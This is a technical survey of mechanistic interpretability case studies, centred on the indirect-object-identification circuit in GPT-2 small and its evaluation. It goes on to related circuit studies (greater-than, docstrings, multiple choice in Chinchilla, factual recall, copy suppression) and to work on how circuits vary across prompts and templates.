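### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Backup heads make it harder to test whether a circuit is correct. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria. Let F(M) be the full model's average logit difference on IOI prompts. Let F(C) be the same average when the output of every head outside the circuit C is replaced by that head's average output on three-name sentences.

**Faithfulness** requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model, so this gap should be small:

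|F(M) − F(C)|

The model scored 3.56 and the gap was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's logit difference.

Faithfulness doesn't detect redundancy. Suppose a model contains two copies of the same mechanism and needs only one. A circuit with one copy would match the model exactly, but it would leave out half of what the model uses. **Completeness** therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when the same heads are removed from both. For every set of heads K inside the circuit, this gap should be small:

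|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

The backslash means "without". In the example, let K be the copy that the researcher found. Removing K leaves the circuit with nothing, but the model can still use its other copy, so the gap is large.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets K, so the researchers tested a selection. Random sets gave small gaps, as did sets made up of a whole class of heads. A greedy search, which built K one head at a time to maximize the gap, found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's whole logit difference. One of the sets it found combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. The researchers couldn't tell from such mixtures what the circuit was missing.

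**Minimality** requires every head in the circuit to matter. For each head v, there should be some set K of other heads for which this difference is large:

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

Removing K first stops other heads from hiding the effect of v. For example, with all four S-inhibition heads removed, the circuit scored 0.24. Restoring only head 8.10 raised the score to 1.01, while restoring only head 7.3 raised it to 0.43.

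Every head changed the score by at least 1% of the model's original logit difference. That is a low threshold, and two backup heads barely met it, with a change from 0.45 to 0.41. The formula also measures only the size of the change, not its direction. With the other two name movers already removed, removing head 9.6 raised the score from 1.91 to 2.11, so this head passed even though the circuit did better without it. In the same results, the complete circuit scores 2.62, or 74% of the model's score, which doesn't match the 87% reported for faithfulness. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

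The most useful result came from comparing the full circuit with a naive circuit of 13 heads, which left out the negative, backup and fuzzy heads. The naive circuit matched the model more closely than the full circuit did, with a faithfulness gap of only 0.1. Its omissions may have cancelled out, because leaving out negative heads raises the score and leaving out helpful heads lowers it. Anyone who checked faithfulness alone would have chosen the naive circuit and missed the study's two most surprising classes of head. Removing heads at random or class by class showed that the naive circuit was less complete, although the greedy search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

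### Using the circuit to predict mistakes

An explanation should also predict what happens on new prompts. If the model finds the answer by detecting repetition, mentioning "Mary" a second time should confuse it. The prompts with an added sentence such as "Mary had a good day" tested this prediction. The added sentence raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4% and cut the average logit difference from 3.55 to 1.23. An extra sentence about John raised the logit difference slightly, to 3.64.

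Wang and colleagues didn't think the circuit was essential for finding these prompts, but knowing it let one of them find them after about an hour's thought. They also didn't fully understand why the prompts worked. The S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", whereas the original prompts had no second "Mary".

The test also shows a gap in the three-step algorithm. If both names are repeated, the second step removes both and leaves nothing to output, but the model usually ranked the right name above the other.

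A small experiment in a forum post, *GPT-2's IOI behavior is defined where the paper's algorithm isn't*, makes this gap clearer. It compared prompts that repeat the recipient's name in the name of a park, as in "John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to", with prompts that use an unrelated name such as "Cedar Park". Over 128 matched pairs, repeating the name lowered accuracy only from 95.4% to 94.5% and the logit difference by 0.23 on average. The duplicate-token heads responded to the second "Mary" about as strongly as they do to a repeated subject, but the S-inhibition heads mostly kept attending to the second "John".

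Detecting a repeated name is therefore not enough to suppress it. The outcome seems to depend on which repeated name the S-inhibition heads attend to, and Wang and colleagues say they could not explain those heads' attention patterns. The forum experiment measured attention without patching any heads, so it doesn't establish the cause. But it suggests that the model distinguishes a person who acts in a sentence from a name that only appears in one, a distinction the three-step algorithm doesn't make.

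### What the explanation leaves out

The 26 heads cannot do the task on their own, and Wang and colleagues left all the MLP layers running in every test of the circuit. Knocking out any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but knocking out all the later layers together brought the logit difference down to −1.1, so the model preferred "John". Something in those layers is necessary, but removing them one at a time couldn't show what. The circuit is better described as an account of how attention heads move information between words, with the MLP layers treated as a black box.

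The researchers also used the model's weights to confirm that name movers copy names, but did no equivalent analysis for most of the other classes of head. They wanted to check how the duplicate-token heads recognise a match and whether these heads copy positions, but ran out of time. Their evidence for those roles comes mainly from attention patterns and patching.

Another weakness is that the results varied a great deal between prompts. The standard deviation of the logit difference was about 40% of its average, and the team had no good explanation. They suspected that the model uses slightly different circuits for different templates, and that the one they found was the most active across the whole set. The object might matter too, since "a dog" is a plausible continuation of "gave a bone to" but less likely after "gave a kiss to". GPT-2 small's frequent failures on some pairs of names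 are probably part of the same variation.

The paper's reviewers at ICLR also objected that the submitted version described the task as completing the sentence with "Mary", when the study measured only whether "Mary" scored higher than "John". The authors clarified this during the review. The programme chairs asked them to discuss the limitations more critically and to justify their claims or tone them down.

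One reviewer questioned the use of averages in the faithfulness test. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 3 and 4, while the circuit's are 1 and 6. Both average 3.5, so the circuit looks perfectly faithful, but it is wrong by 2 on each prompt. Averaging the size of the errors would give 2 instead of 0, and the IOI circuit does much worse on that measure.

The original measure can reasonably be defended on the grounds that, if some of the variation is noise, explaining why the model usually succeeds doesn't require explaining every fluctuation. This defence doesn't help someone who wants to know why the model fails on particular prompts.

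### The causal-scrubbing check

After the paper came out, Variengien, one of its authors, tested the circuit with causal scrubbing, a stricter method that Redwood developed. In this method, a researcher hypothesizes which routes through the model matter. Those routes then receive information from the original prompt, and all others from a different prompt. If the hypothesis is right, the output should barely change. Variengien's replacement prompts used the same template with random names.

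Variengien ran two versions. One directly tested the paper's claim and let the routes between the circuit's heads pass through any MLP layer. The scrubbed model's average logit difference was 1.854, or 50% of the original. The other allowed only direct connections between heads inside the circuit, which excluded the MLP layers in between, but it still allowed every route from the input into certain parts of the circuit. The average logit difference was then 0.831, or 22% of the original.

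The 22% figure is therefore an unfair score for the published circuit, because the paper never claimed that the heads could work without those MLP layers. The fairer comparison is between 50% and the paper's 87%, but Variengien gave two reasons why even these figures are not directly comparable. First, causal scrubbing substitutes activations from another prompt, which does more damage than substituting an average, as the faithfulness test does. Second, causal scrubbing tests individual routes, whereas the faithfulness test keeps or removes whole heads, so a head in the circuit could pass its correct output along any route, including routes the explanation doesn't mention.

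The test may have favoured the circuit. If using the same template also kept the names in the same order, the repeated name was in the right place in the replacement prompts, so the routes outside the circuit still carried a correct position signal, which is the stronger of the two signals. It is unclear from Variengien's description whether the names stayed in the same order.

The results varied widely between prompts, with a standard deviation of 2.127 in the 50% version. With 100 prompts, the average is accurate to within about 0.2, so chance can't explain the shortfall. If the values are roughly normally distributed, the scrubbed model would prefer the wrong name on about a fifth of the prompts, compared with less than 1% for the intact model.

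Variengien concluded that the explanation was worse than its faithfulness score had suggested, but did not think the results seriously undermined the paper. He still considered the circuit one of the best small sets of routes for explaining the behaviour, but thought that many other routes also mattered and that nobody had a concise way to describe them. This is a fair reading, because the circuit identifies real and important parts of the model, but the three-step explanation accounts for perhaps half of the effect under a strict test.

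### What depended on the task and what proved reusable

The arrangement of heads depends on the task. The templates always had two names and repeated one of them, which made a pointer to a position useful. The answer was always in the prompt, so copying heads could do the final step. The arrangement may not carry over to the next model in the family. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found that only a few heads directly affected the output, but some of those heads attended to neither name.

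The roles of individual heads are less tied to IOI. Wang and colleagues ran the model on random tokens repeated in the same order, where names and grammar play no part. The two previous-token heads had the highest scores for attending to the preceding token, and two of the duplicate-token heads were among the top three for attending to an earlier copy. Two of the induction heads behaved as induction heads should. But the fuzzy duplicate-token head, 0.10, didn't show up in this test. Wang and colleagues report no similar check for the S-inhibition heads, whose role is the most specific to the task.

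*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that the IOI circuit shares most of its components with the circuit for a task that seems quite different. This suggests that studying a narrow case can help explain more of the model, although a shared component may still do something different in each circuit, as the induction heads do in IOI.

The most influential discoveries were ones the researchers had not been looking for. The discovery of backup heads changed how researchers interpret ablations on any task. Work on the negative heads led to an account of head 10.7 that covers most of its effect on ordinary text. The task helped with both discoveries because it had a single right answer, which made it obvious when the model recovered after losing its name movers and when a head lowered the score of the right answer. But the task also led researchers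 to give the negative heads a misleading name. Suppressing copies would have looked helpful if the right answer had been a word that wasn't already in the prompt. Researchers had to study ordinary text to find that suppressing copies usually helps and that IOI was an exception.

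## What other early case studies gained and lost by their choice of task

The IOI task had one right answer, one obvious wrong answer and a final step that required only copying. Each of the projects that followed lacked at least one of these features, studied something other than an ordinary trained model, or didn't start from a task.

### When many answers are right

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two digits above 32 make a sensible continuation. They wanted to know how language models do mathematics without specific training, and they chose GPT-2 small because it is small enough to examine in detail. It is weak at most mathematics, so they designed a simple task that it could manage.

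The tokenizer limited which years the researchers could use. GPT-2 splits most years into two tokens, such as "17" and "32", but common ones, including 1700, are single tokens. This meant that "17" was never followed by "00" in training, so a prompt that allowed this answer would have been unfair. The researchers left out the single-token years and filled the template with 120 nouns for things that last, such as "war" and "pilgrimage".

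With so many right answers, the logit difference doesn't suit this task, so Hanna and colleagues added up probabilities instead. If the start year ends in YY,

probability difference = P(years above YY) − P(years up to and including YY).

The measure runs from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 small averaged 0.817 over 10,000 prompts. But a model that always answered "99" would score a perfect 1 without comparing any numbers, so the researchers added a second measure, the probability of YY + 1 minus the probability of YY − 1. The model that always answered "99" would score zero on this measure for almost every prompt. GPT-2 small scored 0.06, and its probabilities rose sharply just after the start year.

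The altered prompts change the last two digits of the start year to 01. A component that raises the probability of years after 32 on the original prompt now raises that of years after 01, so patching its output into the original run gives more probability to years that are too early. This provides a contrast pair even though the task has no single wrong answer.

The circuit they found has seven attention heads and the last four MLP layers. The heads attend to the start year and copy it to the end of the sentence. MLP layers 9 and 10 then raise the logits of later years, while layer 11 raises those of roughly the next 50 years and layer 8 acts mostly through the layers after it. To test the circuit, they let only its routes carry the real start year and gave the rest of the model the start year 01. The probability difference was 0.727, about 89% of the original. When the circuit's routes carried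 01 and the rest of the model received the real start year, the difference fell to −0.366.

The greater-than study also looked inside MLP layer 10, which has 3,072 neurons. Most had almost no effect on the task. No single neuron could do the task alone, because each one raises and lowers the scores of a fixed set of tokens, and the start year changes only how strongly. The ten most important neurons together produced a rough version of greater-than. The study left unclear how these neurons come to respond to the right years. In the input to the MLP layers, the years lay in numerical order along a curve, which suggested that the model might be using something like a number line. But removing the dimensions that contained this order made little difference to performance.

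Hanna and colleagues tested how far the circuit generalised by changing the prompts. With the wording "started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17", the circuit recovered 98.8% of the model's performance. On a rising series of years it recovered only 67.8%, and they had to add another MLP layer and two heads to reach 90.3%. GPT-2 small also used the circuit where it shouldn't. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", it still predicted a later year. But it didn't use the circuit for "1732 is smaller than 17", and repeated the 32 instead. They concluded that the mechanism lay somewhere between memorisation and general mathematical ability, and acknowledged that the MLP layers might work as a lookup table.

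In 2025 the company Goodfire re-examined the task using an attribution graph, which shows how features influenced the output on a single prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, including Hanna, describe the results in a joint article by several laboratories. The prompt was "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Some features responded only to start years ending in a number close to 11, and they made numbers below 11 less likely and numbers above it more likely. Others favoured large numbers whatever the start year. One feature, a parity detector, favoured even end years after odd start years, which is surprising because whether a year is even does not affect whether it comes later.

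The original measure could not have revealed the parity detector. After 1711, the valid endings run from 12 to 99, and half of them are even. Moving probability from odd endings to even ones within that range leaves the total unchanged, so the probability difference stays the same. Hanna and colleagues had explained how the model avoids years that are too early, which is only part of how it chooses a year.

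Goodfire's account has its own weaknesses. The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, which is trained to replace the model's MLP layers while keeping few features active at a time. Lindsey and colleagues think this training probably explains why so many features respond only to a narrow range of years. They give a similar example from addition, where other researchers found numbers arranged in a helix, but attribution graphs showed separate features for different combinations of inputs. Goodfire also inspected only one prompt, and comparing graphs for many start years might reveal a more general mechanism. The narrow features are therefore weak evidence that GPT-2 small itself relies on a collection of special cases. The transcoder's training is a less likely explanation for the parity detector, because a preference for few active features doesn't obviously produce a preference for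 even numbers.

### Small circuits that outperform the whole model

*A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, by Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak, also used a task with a single right answer, and studied it in a toy model with no MLP layers. In a typical prompt, a function's definition lists the arguments "load", "size" and "files" among others, and the docstring has already described "load" and "size". The model should write "files" next. Because there are several plausible wrong answers, Heimersheim and Janiak subtracted the highest logit among the other argument names from the logit for the right one. The difference averaged only 0.5, which corresponds to the right name being about 1.6 times as likely as the most likely wrong one.

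They traced different pieces of information by separately replacing the right answer in the definition, the other arguments there, and the arguments in the docstring. In the definition, heads 1.4 and 2.0 carry information about "size" forward to "files", which records which argument came before "files". At the end of the prompt, head 1.4 acts as an induction head and retrieves "size", the last argument described. Two heads in the final layer match this with the information about "size" stored at "files", and copy "files".

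Head 1.4 therefore has two roles in the same prompt. After the word "param" it attends like an induction head, but at a comma it mostly attends to the last few tokens. The researchers didn't know how it switches between the two. A follow-up on text from the model's training data found many more simple behaviours in this head, so "induction head" describes only part of what it does.

The eight heads in the circuit predicted the right argument 42% of the time when all other heads were patched out, compared with 56% for the whole model and 17% for chance. The main patching experiments missed two of the eight because those heads handle the docstring's layout and line order, which were the same in every prompt. The researchers had to find them by working out what input head 1.4 depended on.

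Adding three more heads raised the score to 58%, slightly above the whole model's. But two of the three seemed to matter only after most of the model had been removed, so they may have been compensating for damage caused by the test. Removing two heads from the intact model raised its accuracy to 72%, so the model's original score was not an upper limit that a complete circuit should approach.

A circuit-analysis library later adopted the docstring circuit as a reference answer for scoring methods. *Docstring official*, a page in the library's documentation, explains that the original write-up left some token positions unspecified, so the library includes every position in a wide range. When the library scores a method at the level of positions, it is therefore comparing the method partly with a guess.

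Gould and colleagues studied a task whose answer isn't in the prompt. After "If today is Monday, tomorrow is", GPT-2 small has to produce "Tuesday" from its knowledge of the week. Head 9.1 was the only head that favoured the next day over the other six for every starting day. Head 10.3 mostly copied the day in the prompt. The researchers thought that copying this wrong answer might still help by keeping names of days above the irrelevant words that head 9.1 also promotes. MLP layer 9 lowered the logit of the day given in the prompt.

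The two heads didn't solve the task on their own. The smallest arrangement that got all seven days right also included MLP layers 0 and 9, discarded most of the residual stream, and forced both heads to attend only to the day. In the intact model, head 9.1 gave an average of 21% of its attention to the day and most of the rest to the marker at the start of the text. Forcing it to attend to the day improved the intact model's predictions too.

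The same arrangement worked for months, except that it gave "Aug" instead of "August". For numbers, an even simpler one answered 83 of 100 prompts correctly. But the intact GPT-2 small was surprisingly bad at the number prompts, so this result can't explain how it answers them. The result shows what head 9.1 can compute under favourable conditions, but a study of a behaviour also has to show that those conditions occur.

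With only seven prompts, researchers can inspect every case, but they have little variation to test a hypothesis on. Gould and colleagues had to get that variation from months and numbers. They left open how head 9.1 turns one day into the next. With the head's attention fixed, this operation is multiplication by a single matrix, which they did not analyse. A commenter on their post reported that the behaviour extends well beyond this head and mentioned a later paper about it.

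### A skill found only in a large model

By 2023 researchers had tested circuit analysis mainly on small models. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues tried it on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. They needed a task simple enough to analyse but too hard for small models, and chose multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark.

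Answering a multiple-choice question takes both knowledge and the ability to give the letter of the chosen answer. A smaller, 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model scored 32% when the researchers compared the answer texts, but only 26% when they compared the letters, where guessing gives 25%. The largest model scored 65% on texts and 68% on letters. The researchers also made questions that required no knowledge, such as which option matches a given fragment of a word, and again only the largest model beat chance. They suspected this was because multiple-choice questions are rare in training data, not because the skill is inherently difficult.

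They restricted the study to six subjects the model was good at and ended each prompt with "Answer: (", so that the next token should be a letter. Their main measure was the correct letter's logit minus the average logit of A, B, C and D. Like the logit difference in IOI, it isolates the choice between the possible answers.

Of Chinchilla's 5,200 attention heads and MLP layers, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers accounted for 80% of the direct effects in favour of the correct letter. Patching these 45 together recovered most of the model's performance, so the methods for locating important components worked at this scale.

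Only some of these components followed a rule that would work for any question. The "correct letter" heads attended to the label of the right answer and copied it. Other heads attended mostly to one fixed letter whatever the answer was, and most of the MLP layers strongly favoured one or two letters when those were correct. Benchmark accuracy alone does not show this mixture of general and letter-specific behaviour.

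Lieberum and colleagues then tried to work out what information the correct letter heads use to find the label. They could reduce the queries and keys of these heads to three dimensions without harming performance on the original questions. But they had subtracted the average, and the averages of four groups, one for each letter, then fit into three dimensions whatever the model. The number therefore probably reflects the four options as much as anything about Chinchilla.

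The researchers hypothesised that the three dimensions represent an item's place in a list, so that "B" means "second". If so, replacing the labels with random capital letters should make no difference. But with random letters, the reduced heads recovered only a third to a half of the performance expected from the results with the original labels. Changing the punctuation between options had little effect. The whole model did badly with the labels 1 to 4, so the researchers could learn little about the heads from that test. They concluded that the heads use both the item's place in the list and the identity of the letter. They wrote out a head's operation as a short program, but acknowledged that its variable names were only approximately correct.

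Much of the circuit remained unknown. The researchers found some heads that pass information from the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt, but left for future work how the model knows which answer is right. They also couldn't satisfactorily explain why the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. The choice of task did at least allow a fair test of scale, which showed that finding a few dozen relevant components among thousands is feasible, but that working out what information they use takes a lot of work and gave mixed results.

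### Behaviour with no rule to find

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) deliberately chose factual recall, a task that most screening would rule out. Earlier projects had relied on a behaviour depending on a few components, but Nanda and colleagues wanted to study a computation spread over many neurons because nobody knew how to analyse one. They expected factual recall to involve such computations because a model always has more useful facts to learn, so training favours storing them compactly, with each neuron helping to represent several. This is called superposition.

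The second post in Google DeepMind's series on factual recall describes finding a narrow task as a necessary step towards understanding how the model recalls facts. The team used Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". They chose 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football, which gave them three simple answers to compare without making the facts any less arbitrary. Names were useful too. Many people are called Michael or Jordan, so the model can't store the sport with either token alone and has to combine them first.

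The team got as far as a clear outline of the mechanism. Early attention layers gather the parts of the athlete's name at the surname, and the next few MLP layers turn the name into a representation of the person. A linear projection can then extract the sport from that representation, and later layers use it to answer. The team reduced the lookup to five MLP layers, which could recall the sport with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of athletes.

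They could not explain what happened inside those five layers. They found no small group of neurons responsible and no interpretable intermediate steps. Cutting the connections between the layers damaged performance, so each layer must depend on what the earlier ones have done. This ruled out the simple possibility that each layer does the same lookup in parallel and the results add up.

The researchers suspect there may be little else to find. In IOI, the same short rule works for any two names, so a model can learn it and apply it to new pairs. But nothing about the name "Michael Jordan" implies basketball, and a model that memorises thousands of such facts may not need meaningful intermediate steps. The researchers also trained small models to match pairs of numbers with arbitrary labels, and these were no easier to interpret, even though the researchers knew all the data. They did not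 publish the details because the results were uniformly negative.

Nanda and colleagues said they couldn't rule out that the structure exists. They recommended treating the early layers as a lookup table and studying how later layers use the result. Looking back, one of the researchers called the findings fairly negative and said the project had taken too long, but thought it had usefully shifted his research away from trying to reverse-engineer everything. The lesson applies most directly to recalling facts about a single named thing. Multi-step recall may have more structure, because the steps could follow a rule.

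### Starting with a component

McDougall and colleagues started with a single head in GPT-2 small rather than a task. They asked what head 10.7, one of the two that lower the right answer's logit in IOI, does on all kinds of text.

They compared the model's predictions on web text with and without the head, then sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head affected most. They found copy suppression in 80% of the sample. For example, the head lowers the logit of "Adobe" after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess".

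Next, they checked this description against the head's weights. If the head attends to a token, it should lower that token's logit specifically. For about 85% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten that the head lowered most. The head should also attend to earlier occurrences of the word the model is about to predict. For about 96% of the vocabulary, the best match for a predicted token was the same token. These checks are idealised, because real activations contain other information, but they cover almost the whole vocabulary, which no set of prompts could do.

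The headline figure of 76.9% comes from a comparison between two ablations. One removes the head's direct effect entirely, while the other keeps only the part that performs copy suppression. Let D be the average change that an ablation makes to the model's predicted probabilities, measured by a standard quantity called KL divergence. Then

share explained = 1 − D(keeping only copy suppression) / D(removing the head).

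Suppose removing the head changes the predictions by 0.100 and keeping only copy suppression changes them by 0.023. The share explained is then 1 − 0.023/0.100, or 77%.

The main benefit of starting with a component is that the explanation covers ordinary text from the beginning, not just a template. This approach can also connect findings from different tasks. On repeated sequences of random tokens, head 10.7 suppresses the correct continuation more strongly than any other head in GPT-2 small, for the same reason as in IOI. McDougall and colleagues took this as a warning that a component can seem to run a task-specific algorithm when it is doing something more general.

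A drawback of this method is that explaining one head doesn't explain how the model performs any task. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and head 10.7 was a favourable choice because most of its effect goes straight to the output. Studies of narrow tasks, including IOI, had also already identified it. A researcher starting with a random head might not find one main role to describe.

The study also left open why the model has such a head. Removing its direct effect changed GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, which fits Wang and colleagues' guess that negative heads help the model hedge. But McDougall and colleagues point out that the head's effect on confidence could be a side effect of suppressing copies. They found similar heads in GPT-2 medium and weaker examples in Pythia models, but did not work out the mechanism in either.

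### The studies compared

| Subject | Model | Reason for the choice | Main result | Left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Greater-than** | GPT-2 small | Simple mathematics in a small model | Circuit keeps about 89% of the probability difference | How the MLP neurons compare years |
| **Docstring arguments** | Four-layer attention-only model | It did much better than a three-layer model | Eight heads score 42%, against 56% for the whole model | How head 1.4 switches roles |
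| **Next day, month or number** | GPT-2 small | Short sequence with a clear answer | Two heads and two MLP layers get all seven days right, with forced attention | How head 9.1 finds the next item |
| **Multiple choice** | Chinchilla 70B | Rule-like skill missing from smaller models | 45 components account for 80% of positive direct effects | What the heads represent, and how the model knows the answer |
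| **Athletes' sports** | Pythia 2.8B | Expected to involve many neurons | Five MLP layers recall the sport with 86% accuracy | How those layers do the lookup |
| **Copy suppression** | GPT-2 small | A negative head seen in several tasks | One role explains 76.9% of the head's effect | When, how strongly and why it acts |

The percentages in the main results can't be used to rank the studies because they measure different things: a circuit's accuracy, its share of direct effects, and the share of one head's behaviour.

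In most of these projects, researchers found it easier to trace where information goes than to explain how the model transforms it. They could follow a year, a day or an athlete's name to the component that used it, but had more trouble explaining what happened next. The docstring study went further partly because the model only had to copy the answer from the prompt and had no MLP layers. Researchers who choose a task whose answer isn't in the prompt should expect to explain only part of the computation, and should decide beforehand whether a partial explanation would still be useful.

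Some of the most useful evidence came from changing the prompts after the circuit was known. Reversing "started" and "ended" triggered the greater-than circuit in the wrong context. Replacing Chinchilla's letters with random ones showed that its heads do more than track a place in a list. Both tests stayed close to the original task and kept the same kind of answer, so the results were easy to compare. Replacing the letters with numbers was less informative because the whole model failed. Before settling on a behaviour, it helps to check that such variations exist and that the model can do at least some of them.

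Researchers often gave components names that turned out to be too narrow or too broad. "Negative name mover" described an effect on one set of sentences, "induction head" covered only part of what head 1.4 does, and "Nth item" left out the identity of the letter. Until someone has looked at a component on ordinary text, a label is safer if it includes the prompts on which researchers tested the component.

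## Checking whether the behaviour has a single mechanism

To speak of "the IOI circuit" is to assume that the model handles every prompt in the dataset in the same way. Automatic circuit-search methods build in this assumption. A typical method scores every edge on every prompt by estimating how much patching that edge would change the output. It then averages the scores over the dataset and keeps the highest-scoring edges. The result is always one circuit, even if the model uses one mechanism on half the prompts and another on the rest. An edge that scores 1 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest has the same average as an edge that scores 0.5 on every prompt.

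A behaviour with one name may involve several mechanisms, as when a model recalls common sums from memory but calculates unusual ones. Different searches may also find different circuits for the same mechanism. If heads A and B do the same job, one search may keep A and another may keep B, and a researcher comparing the results may wrongly conclude that there are two mechanisms.

### The IOI circuit on prompts that break its algorithm

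GPT-2 small usually gets prompts that repeat both names right, although the three-step algorithm gives no answer for them. Wang and colleagues tested only the whole model on such prompts. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested the circuit, in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They generated 200 each of standard prompts, prompts that add "Mary was happy", and prompts that also add "Mary sat on a bench".

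| Mentions of "Mary" | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The extra mentions made the task harder for the model, but the circuit still did well and outperformed the model on both new kinds of prompt. Its advantage came from the way the test works, so it doesn't count as a success for the circuit.

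Researchers test a circuit by replacing everything outside it with averages. Here, that blocked every word except the second "John" from reaching the heads that detect repetition. This makes no difference on standard prompts, where "John" is the only repeated name. On the new prompts, the intact model also detects the second "Mary", and one of the S-inhibition heads, 8.6, splits its attention between the two repeated names. In the isolated circuit, the same head attends mainly to "John", which is always the wrong answer, so the name movers always receive the correct signal. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 hacking", after the second mention of the subject.

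A score well above 1 is therefore as much of a warning as one well below 1. Someone who checked only whether the circuit got the new prompts right would have concluded that it explained the model's behaviour on them.

When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the altered prompts, they found all the original heads again, with extra edges from the added words. The new circuits shared 92% of their edges with the original when the name "Mary" appeared twice, and 85% when it appeared three times. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. This is fair for the heads, which the model seems to reuse, but the published set of edges doesn't generalise in the same way, and the three-step algorithm doesn't generalise at all.

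### One faithful circuit from two tasks

The IOI variants test whether an explanation holds for new prompts. The model may also use several mechanisms on the original dataset, and a good faithfulness score won't show this.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, demonstrated the problem by mixing tasks on purpose. One task was addition. Another was entity binding, in which the model reads a list of objects and the boxes they are in, such as a key in box D and a rose in box C, and then has to name the object in one of the boxes. They searched for a circuit on each task alone and on an even mixture of the two, keeping the top 5% of edges each time. They scored faithfulness on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 is no better than having no circuit. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters:

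| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Even mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither the addition circuit nor the entity-binding circuit works on the other task, so the model probably handles the two tasks differently. Yet the circuit found on a mixture of both tasks is as faithful to addition as the addition circuit, and more faithful to entity binding than the entity-binding circuit. Of its edges, 28% belonged to both single-task circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit, 55% only to the entity-binding circuit, and 2% to neither. The search had combined two circuits into one. The same thing happened with other pairs of tasks, in GPT-2 small and a Qwen model, and with two other ways of scoring edges.

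A single task could contain a less obvious mixture than addition and boxes. To test this, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks. The variants kept the rule that determines the answer and changed the complexity (two people or three), the syntax (active or passive) or the subject matter (names or single letters). For each variant, they found a circuit using 600 prompts and tested it on 200 others.

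They then tried each circuit on other variants of the same task. Suppose a circuit found on variant i is tested on variant j. Its shortfall is

faithfulness of j's own circuit on j − faithfulness of i's circuit on j.

A shortfall counted as a failure only if it was larger than chance variation between test prompts could explain. Comparing with variant j's own circuit matters because j may simply be harder to explain with so few edges.

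Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither. Those seven, four from IOI and three from entity binding, are the best evidence that one task label can cover separate mechanisms. A one-way transfer is harder to interpret, because one mechanism may include the other or the two may merely overlap.

The totals depend heavily on entity binding, which supplied 101 of the 136 pairs. Of the other 35 pairs, 15 transferred both ways, 16 one way and 4 neither way. All nine pairs from a sequence-repetition task transferred both ways. How widely a single circuit applies therefore varies by task, and the overall proportion is little help in predicting the result for a new task.

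Entity binding also shows that the boundary between mechanisms may be gradual. In the Qwen model, a circuit found on questions about the first item in the list scored 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Transfer weakened steadily as the positions moved further apart. A dataset with questions about only the first item would give a faithful circuit without revealing this decline.

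Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before searching for circuits. Their method scores every edge for each prompt, clusters prompts with similar scores, and runs an ordinary circuit search on each cluster. It doesn't need labels for which variant each prompt came from. The resulting circuits differed in which prompts they explained well. The researchers treat the clusters as hypotheses about different mechanisms, which is sensible because prompts can have different edge scores even when the model processes them the same way.

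### Templates that give different circuits

Changing a sentence's template often changes the circuit too. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied subject-verb agreement with 15 sentence patterns, each in a singular and a plural version. They took 1,000 prompts and found a separate circuit for each one. For every pair of circuits, they calculated the overlap:

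overlap = edges in both circuits / edges in at least one of them.

Overlap ranges from 0, for circuits with no edges in common, to 1, for identical circuits. In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups barely overlapped. Wu and colleagues also found that circuits depended on the template for IOI and greater-than, and in a second model, Pythia-160M.

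People can phrase a task in endless ways. Some researchers conclude that a complete circuit for a task may therefore be impossible to find, and that nobody can reliably predict how changing a task's circuit will affect the model's behaviour on an unfamiliar template.

To support the point about prediction, they took a circuit found on "The senators like to watch television shows and" and applied it to "The teachers the parent". The score was the probability of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one. On the second prompt, the intact model scored 0.12 and the circuit found on that prompt scored 0.07, but the first prompt's circuit scored −0.22. They conclude that the first prompt's circuit pushed the model towards the wrong verb form.

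A simpler explanation for the score of −0.22 is that the borrowed circuit did nothing. In this test, everything outside the circuit keeps its activations from the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", which calls for the other verb form. If the circuit carried no useful information, the model would behave as if it had read the corrupted prompt, and the score would still be negative. We would need the corrupted prompt's own score to rule this out. Transfer mostly worked in the opposite direction, with the circuit from "The teachers the parent" scoring 0.26 on the senators prompt, where the intact model scored 0.35.

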